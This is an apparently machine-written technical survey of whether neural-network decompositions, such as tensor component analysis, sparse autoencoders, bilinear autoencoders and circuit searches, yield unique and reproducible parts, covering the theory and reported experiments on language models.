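Unlike its weights, a network's activations vary with the input, and this variation can help determine the activations' parts. The activations at one layer form a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, but a matrix alone doesn't determine its parts. To determine them, researchers can look for a third mode or assume that only a few features are active at a time.

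### When a third mode helps

Rearranging a matrix into a three-way array doesn't ensure that rank-one terms will fit it. If we cut a recording of 1,000 tokens into ten texts of 100 tokens and stack them, each part must have the same profile over positions in every text, with only its overall strength changing, for rank-one terms to fit. But the 40th token of one text usually has nothing to do with the 40th token of another.

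Neuroscientists often have a real third mode, because they repeat the same experiment many times. In 2018 Williams and colleagues proposed tensor component analysis, which is a CP decomposition of an array of neurons, moments within a trial, and trials. *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, a study of premotor cortex, writes the activity of neuron n at time t in trial k as approximately

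Σᵣ wₙᵣ bₜᵣ aₖᵣ.

Here wₙᵣ is neuron n's weight in component r, bₜᵣ is the component's time course within a trial, and aₖᵣ is its strength in trial k. With 100 neurons, 50 time points and 200 trials, five components replace a million measurements with 1,750 numbers.

Suppose that one group of neurons responds more strongly as an animal learns, while another responds more weakly as the animal tires. Each trial then gives a different mixture of the same two rank-one matrices, as in Jennrich's theorem. If the responses of both groups changed in proportion, we could determine only the sum of the two matrices. According to *WormTensor*, the method found gradual changes in the activity of mouse neurons as learning progressed.

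The model fails if the timing varies between trials. Suppose a group of neurons fires once per trial, at the first moment in trial 1, the second in trial 2 and the third in trial 3. The matrix of trials by moments is the 3×3 identity, so the model needs three components to describe one kind of event. All three have the same neuron vector, so mixtures of them can fit the data equally well, and the three we get are arbitrary.

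Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, argue that recordings often meet only part of the condition. For example, neurons may fire in a fixed sequence, each with its own time course, or learning may change which neurons follow the same time course. Each term in their method combines an unrestricted matrix with a vector, which can belong to any of the three modes. In a simulation with two such components, the method recovered both, whereas tensor component analysis needed many more. But this flexibility can make the decomposition non-unique, as when all the vectors belong to the same mode and the model is an ordinary matrix factorisation.

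The best choice of mode also depends on the brain area. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* found that recordings from visual cortex were simplest along the neuron mode, while those from motor cortex were simplest along the mode for experimental conditions.

The premotor study hid a random 25 percent of the entries and tested how well the model predicted them. This test can show when a model has too many components but, like the residuals in chemistry, it can't show whether a split is unique. *Unexpected events trigger task-independent signaling in VIP and excitatory neurons* ran its whole analysis 100 times to allow for differences between fits. Split-half analysis over trials would be a stricter test.

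### Possible third modes in a language model

Token positions line up if all the prompts follow a template. In "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", the fourth word always names a country, so an array indexed by prompt, position and coordinate makes sense. Each feature must still have the same profile over positions in every prompt, although attention can move information differently depending on the words.

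Layers share the coordinates of the residual stream, so we can compare directions between them. If one layer writes a feature and later layers don't change it, the feature keeps both its direction and its strength. But two such features from the same layer have the same profile over layers, so the layer mode can't separate them.

Heads are less promising. Each head's queries and keys have their own arbitrary coordinates, so the third coordinate of one head is unrelated to the third coordinate of another. The heads' outputs share the stream's coordinates, but each head of GPT-2 writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional stream, and two random subspaces of this size share only the zero vector. Each component would then belong to a single head, and all the components of one head would have the same profile over heads, so they could mix.

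Researchers could also create a third mode by writing every sentence in several styles. This works if changing the style multiplies each feature's strength by a factor that doesn't depend on the sentence. The assumption is doubtful even for formality, since a formal rewrite changes a casual sentence more than an already formal one.

Tarasov and colleagues know of only a few interpretability studies that analyse multilinear structure. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) applies CP decomposition to language models' internal representations to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). This use doesn't require each component to be a unique part of the model.

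### A tensor for the whole transformer

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses a tensor for a different purpose, which is to represent the whole transformer, for a given input, as a linear map from input vectors to output vectors. The tensor has four modes, which index the input token, the input coordinate, the output token and the output coordinate.

To build this map, they fix the attention weights and the numbers by which normalisation layers divide at their values on that input. They also replace each activation function φ(z) with multiplication by φ(z)/z, fixed in the same way. For ReLU, this factor is 1 when z = 3 and 0 when z = −2. Every sub-layer is now linear, and combining the sub-layers gives the tensor.

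The tensor has about 5.9 billion entries for 100 tokens of 768 coordinates each, and it changes with the input. To make it readable, Atad and colleagues reduce it to a table of how much each input token contributes to each output token. In tests that perturbed the input, their method reflected the model's behaviour better than earlier ways of combining attention matrices.

This tensor describes how the model acts on one input, but doesn't split the computation into unique parts. Other linear maps also give the right output, because when a network multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, we can hold either one fixed and treat the product as linear in the other. Atad and colleagues fix the attention weights, so they credit a head's output to the tokens it copies from, not to whatever made the head attend to them.

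### Sparsity instead of a third mode

Sparse autoencoders write an activation x as Dz, where D is the dictionary of features and the code z has only a few nonzero entries, at most m. For a known dictionary, the code is unique if the k-rank of D is at least 2m, meaning that every set of 2m columns of D is linearly independent. If two such codes z and z′ gave the same x, D(z − z′) would be zero. But z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries, so it must be zero too, and the codes are equal.

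For example, the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have k-rank two, so codes with one active feature are unique. But (2, 1) equals both 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) and (1, 0) + (1, 1), so codes with two active features aren't unique.

In 768 dimensions, this condition allows up to 384 active features, far more than most sparse autoencoders use. But if some columns are nearly dependent, codes can differ greatly even when the reconstruction error is small. Theorems for inexact data therefore require Dz to have nearly the same length as z for every sufficiently sparse z, which is called the restricted isometry property.

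Checking every possible combination of features is impractical, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* requires the property only for combinations that occur in the data. It also proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different features. Two researchers with the same dictionary could therefore disagree about which features a text contains.

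### What it takes to identify the dictionary

To identify D as well, the data must contain enough different combinations of features. Suppose there are three independent features, and each activation combines two of them. If all three pairs occur, the activations lie in three planes. Any two of the planes meet in a line, and the three lines are the directions of the features. If features 2 and 3 never occur together, only two planes remain. They meet along feature 1, but features 2 and 3 could each be almost any other direction in their own planes.

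The theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* similarly requires that, for each feature, there are pairs of activations that share that feature and no other. The strengths of the active features must also vary enough. If two autoencoders meet these conditions and the restricted isometry condition, their dictionaries and codes agree approximately, apart from order and sign, and the disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mean squared error was still 0.15 to 0.18 for activations scaled to length one, so it is unclear how much agreement the theorem guarantees there.

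Even a unique dictionary can reflect the training objective more than the network. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) studies autoencoders trained with a penalty proportional to the total activation of their features. He proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another feature is.

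Suppose a network represents base64 text (data written as letters and digits) with one direction, and adds a perpendicular direction of the same length for digits in that text. If each direction has its own feature, a digit has a total activation of 2. If a single feature for "digits in base64" combines both directions, a digit has an activation of only √2, or about 1.4. The penalty on total activation therefore favours separate features for digits and other characters over a general base64 feature. Even if every run found these separate features, that wouldn't show that the network lacks a general one.

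### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, varied more than L1 autoencoders, which penalize total activation, even at the same sparsity.

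In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured this for individual features. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the seventh layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. This allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions almost never come that close.

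On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most of the variation was between features that nearly always reappeared and a smaller group that almost never did. The table compares several types of autoencoder, including JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

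| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible features but the least accurate reconstruction. Allowing more active features in TopK improves reconstruction but makes the features less reproducible. Longer training helps only up to a point, since about 8 percent of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

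The unstable features mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable or unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable features still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 39 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for stable features. Stable features were also the most likely to have a match in the next layer, so some directions persist between layers.

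A plausible description of a feature isn't evidence that the feature is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic interpretation could still give the features high scores.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the subspaces they spanned were similar from run to run. The main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. One explanation is that the runs produce different vectors within the same subspace, as different factorisations of a matrix do.

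The overlap alone is fairly weak evidence because the subspace is large. Its effective dimension, which gives less weight to directions the features barely use, was 59 to 65 percent of the 768 available. A random subspace of 475 dimensions would capture, on average, about 62 percent of a random vector's squared length.

A synthetic test shows how the proposed mechanism could work. Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, with eight active at a time. They placed 20 features in a single plane and gave the other 80 random directions. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. We might expect this from the condition on sparse codes, because eight active features would require the dictionary's k-rank to be at least 16. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent,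 so the k-rank here is at most two. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### Attempts to make the features identifiable

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each feature's bias during training so that the feature is active at a target frequency. It proves that a version of this method recovers every true feature if the activations are sparse, nonnegative combinations of features and meet further statistical conditions. The practical version divides the features into groups with different target frequencies. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it reconstructed activations about as well as the best alternatives and gave more consistent features than TopK. Nobody knows whether a language model's activations meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that these features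 are the true ones.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the features a fixed order by training the first few to reconstruct the activations as well as possible on their own, then a larger initial group, and so on. According to their theorem, the method recovers the true dictionary if every 2m of its columns are independent, but the example with the missing pair shows that this condition isn't enough without varied data.

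In a simulation with 100 true features, the ordered features had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for a standard TopK autoencoder. On Gemma-2 2B, the order and the earliest features were more consistent between runs than with existing methods, but the average similarity over all features was lower. A consistent order alone adds little to a mechanistic claim, since reordering the features is a harmless change.

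*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tested three changes to TopK, adding them one at a time. The first allows negative activations, so one feature can represent two opposite directions. The second penalises overlap between features that might be active together. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its code in several steps. The table compares two runs by the average cosine similarity of their matched features and by the overlap between the sets of features they activate on the same input (the number in both sets divided by the number in either).

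| Version | Synthetic data: features | Synthetic data: active sets | Pythia-160M: features | Pythia-160M: active sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With multi-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full method solved the synthetic problem, where the activations were sparse combinations of randomly chosen features. On Pythia it gave the most accurate reconstruction but the least stable features. The paper attributes this instability to the difficulty of training. But Pythia's activations may not be sparse combinations of a fixed set of features, in which case better training wouldn't help.

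Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK dictionary. The method selects reproducible features but does not explain why they are reproducible. Some of them also became less reproducible during the additional training.

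### Bilinear autoencoders on Qwen 3.5

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* describes autoencoders whose latents, or features, are quadratic in the input x. Latent i is zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx, where Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix. The sum Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ reconstructs xxᵀ, the matrix of products of pairs of x's coordinates, rather than x itself. The reconstruction can't distinguish x from −x, because both give the same products.

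The paper compares three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model:

- atomic latents, each a single square (w·x)²;
- composite latents, each a weighted sum of a few squares from a shared list;
- unrestricted quadratic latents.

The unrestricted version had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic version the highest. Most composite latents needed no more than about five dimensions. One is active on references to the United States, with small clusters for the separate tokens of "U.S.". A latent like this can describe a group of related activations that a standard autoencoder would divide among several features. The squares inside it span a unique subspace, but the individual squares are no more unique than those of any other quadratic form.

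To measure how similar two autoencoders are, the paper uses two scores. The per-latent score pairs the latents of one autoencoder with those of the other, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then measures how well the pairs agree. The global score ignores individual latents and compares what the autoencoders do together. If we write each Wᵢ as a long vector and make these vectors the columns of a matrix W, then K = WWᵀ is the map from the products xxᵀ to their reconstruction. For two autoencoders with maps K and K′, the global score is

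1 − ‖K − K′‖² / (‖K‖² + ‖K′‖²),

where ‖K‖² is the sum of the squared entries of K.

Among autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by just 15 to 50 percent, although the global score was above 90 percent when the sparsity levels were similar. Between different versions, such as atomic and composite, individual latents agreed even less, but the global score stayed high.

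The scores can differ this much because K doesn't determine W. WWᵀ stays the same if we replace W by WG, where G is any matrix that only rotates or reflects. Suppose one autoencoder has the latents x₁² and x₂², and another has (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2. Both have the same K, so the global score is 100 percent, but the cosine similarity between a latent from one and a latent from the other is at most 0.71. With more latents, the similarity can be lower. If we mix 16 perpendicular latents in equal proportions, each new latent has a similarity of at most 0.25 with any of the old ones.

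Atomic latents allow less mixing, because a mixture of squares is usually not a square. In the example, only the first autoencoder is atomic. This fits the paper's finding that the disagreement was greatest for composite latents.

A global score of 90 percent still allows a substantial difference between K and K′. If they have the same size, K − K′ can be about 45 percent as large as either, because the score uses squared sizes. The autoencoders also had different sparsity penalties, so some of the disagreement between latents comes from the change in objective. Measuring how much disagreement remains under the same objective would require comparing runs that differ only in their random seed.

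## Whether a mechanistic claim needs unique parts

Two runs of a sparse autoencoder often return different features, and two parameter decompositions of the same model return different components. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The disagreement is easiest to follow in a network small enough that researchers can list nearly all of its possible explanations.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

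In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small MLPs to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They asked which simpler gates the network combined to compute XOR, and which neurons computed those gates.

They searched in two ways, both of which researchers also use on language models. The first starts with a circuit. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 such labellings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

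The second way starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Suppose we think a certain neuron holds an intermediate result. We record its activation on one input, insert it into a run on another input, and check whether the same swap in the algorithm changes the output in the same way. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both passed this test perfectly, and they could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

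Some of this variety is harmless. For another XOR network, the paper lists four algorithms that passed. One combines "not both" with "at least one", and another negates "both or neither". These two differ only in whether a neuron's high activation counts as 1 or 0.

Other differences are real. One circuit in that network has 24 labellings. In two of them, the last hidden layer computes the same intermediate results x and y, but the output neuron computes "not x" in one and "y and not x" in the other. These gates differ only when x and y are both 0, which happens on none of the four inputs. Some neurons also have three levels of activation, so their gate depends on where we set the threshold between 0 and 1.

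When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Adding noise to the inputs during training nearly halved the number of circuits, but each circuit then had more labellings, so the total rose. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

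Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, and in their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They leave open whether this is a problem. Several explanations may be enough for predicting or controlling a network, but understanding it may require stricter criteria, such as a causal reason for each component left out. Their networks were tiny, but they argue that anyone who expects larger models to have unique explanations should show why.

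### Should separate runs agree?

One argument for requiring unique parts is that scientific findings must be reproducible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) make this argument for sparse autoencoders in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, a position paper. If each training run returns different features, researchers can't replicate a finding about one of them and must label the features again each time. Using a feature to steer a model also presupposes that the feature is well defined. Song and colleagues accept features from a single run for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measured consistency across runs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note other recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims.

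Song and colleagues also argue that consistency is achievable. They paired the features of two runs one to one and averaged the absolute cosine similarities. TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80, but this figure is favourable because they chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common, so a rare feature that matters for safety could be among the least reliable. Features with similar vectors also had similar interpretations. When a language model compared descriptions of the paired features, it gave the most similar pairs 8.3 out of 10 on average and the least similar 1.7.

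But a method can be reproducible because it always applies the same convention, as with the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer. Two runs can also disagree when both are accurate. Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 features to represent 80 true ones. Its features matched the true ones with a similarity of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. When an autoencoder has more features than it needs, several can fit the same true feature about equally well, and each run may learn different ones.

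Consistency also depends on the experiment. Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent than those with an L1 penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Checking consistency can still expose features that only look meaningful, as it did for the GPT-2 with random weights.

### Choosing the split that is easiest to interpret

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, the autoencoders gave similar reconstructions from different latents. The paper therefore suggests asking which split is the most interpretable among those with competitive reconstruction, and worrying less about which one is true.

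Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so a physicist can use whichever suits the problem. Similarly, someone who studies how a model represents countries might want one latent for all references to the United States, while someone who studies spelling might want a separate latent for each token of "U.S.".

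The comparison with physics no longer holds when researchers edit a network. In the layer with French and legal texts, for example, deleting the first unit is a different edit in each version, and we can't tell from good reconstruction which edit will have the effect we want. The paper leaves causal tests of its latents to future work.

Competing splits are also rarely equally accurate, so someone must decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler account, such as the paper's single squares. Ease of interpretation is weak evidence that a feature plays a role in the model's computation, because even features of a random network can have convincing descriptions.

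### Claims that hold for every split

A more cautious answer is to claim only what all the splits that fit have in common, so that finding another split of the same kind can't refute the claim. For example, the function a softmax head computes determines its score matrix S. If a head scores "France" above "Japan" for a certain query, it does so however we factor S into query and key vectors. Likewise, all the shortest splits of a quadratic output into squares depend on the same subspace of inputs.

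The unstable features of Gerasimov and colleagues suit this approach well because their subspace was more reproducible than the features themselves. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features from their directions alone worked about equally well on other runs.

But we may learn little from the shared properties. The subspace of unstable features takes up much of the activation space, and we can't tell from S alone which part of a head links verbs to their subjects. If we report only shared properties, we might also give up on individual features too early. In their synthetic test with 20 features in one plane, Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the individual features by clustering the examples on which only one unstable feature was active.

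Circuits for the same task may share hardly any parts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". They treated the model as a graph whose edges connect each head or MLP to later ones, and looked for sets of edges that could do the task with all other edges set to zero. After finding one set, they searched for another with a penalty for overlap. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46. As the search continued to 20 sets, the part common to all of them kept shrinking. Chen and colleagues even found a set of three edges, and could still find good alternatives after removing any one of the three.

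Whether the intact model uses all these circuits is less clear. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set and kept every other edge, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about what guessing between the two names would give. Yet the remaining edges included 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second set, which had done the task perfectly alone. Either the 96 edges shared by both sets are disproportionately important, or the second set works only when other edges are switched off.

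Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found much more shared structure. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges, even when only the random sample of words changed. But in the four larger models, the edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. They also found no sign of separate mechanisms when they swapped activations between frequency groups. They checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers to follow two different rules, which the tests distinguished.

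Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't penalise overlap, which may explain much of the difference. A search without that penalty can keep finding the same core even if a search with it can find circuits that lack the core. We also can't assume that alternative circuits are interchangeable, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the ones it found were not.

### Unique terms that the network never computes

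A split can be unique without describing how the network computes its outputs. The bilinear layer from the earlier example writes x₁² + x₂² in one output direction and 2x₁x₂ in another. Its symmetrised tensor has a unique CP decomposition, whose two terms are the squares of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. But a layer with three hidden units could produce the same outputs by computing x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, with no unit computing the sum or the difference.

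Kruskal's theorem only rules out other splits into at most two rank-one terms, so it doesn't exclude this layer. Training doesn't have to produce a layer with the fewest possible units.

We can detect the mistake by deleting parts, but not from the outputs alone, because the CP terms reproduce them exactly. The table shows what remains of the two outputs after deletion when x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| What we delete | First output | Second output |
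|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| The unit for x₁² | 1 | 2 |
| The unit for x₂² | 1 | 2 |
| The unit for x₁x₂ | 2 | 0 |
| The CP term for x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| The CP term for x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 2 |

No single unit has the effect that either CP term would predict. Someone with the weights could check this by looking at the three units, but the same mistake is harder to notice when we only have a tensor of recorded activations.

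### What interventions can add

Interventions can also create situations that never arise on ordinary inputs. In the XOR network, the readings "not x" and "y and not x" agree on all four inputs. On the input (1, 1), x is 1 and y is 0. If we replace x with its value from the input (0, 1), x and y are both 0, so "not x" predicts 1 and "y and not x" predicts 0. Similarly, feeding new vectors to a layer can reveal scores that have no effect on the output after attention has collapsed.

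*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of such tests, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. But the tests also depend on assumptions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable conditions, we can match any network to any algorithm if we allow arbitrarily complicated maps between activations and the algorithm's variables. Most studies allow only linear maps, so a successful match is evidence only if we have reason to think that the network encodes information linearly, just as a uniqueness theorem is useful only if its class of models is appropriate.

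An intervention may also make a network do something it normally doesn't. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which one side warned that changing activations can switch on dormant pathways. The other side replied that the resulting explanation still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour. That may be enough for someone who wants to control the model, but it doesn't show how the model works without intervention.

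The choice of replacement values matters too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had a small Qwen model choose a country's capital from two options and selected 12 influential neurons. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The answer depended on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, with no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

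In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions. For example, the answer to one question about *The Lion King* is Scar, but the model must first identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question that asks only for the main character into the two-step question. Across three small models, this kind of change made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

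Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened mostly when the model had been less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was unrelated to Simba. The experiment supports the claim that these neurons can change the answer, but not that only they can, or that they store the name Simba.
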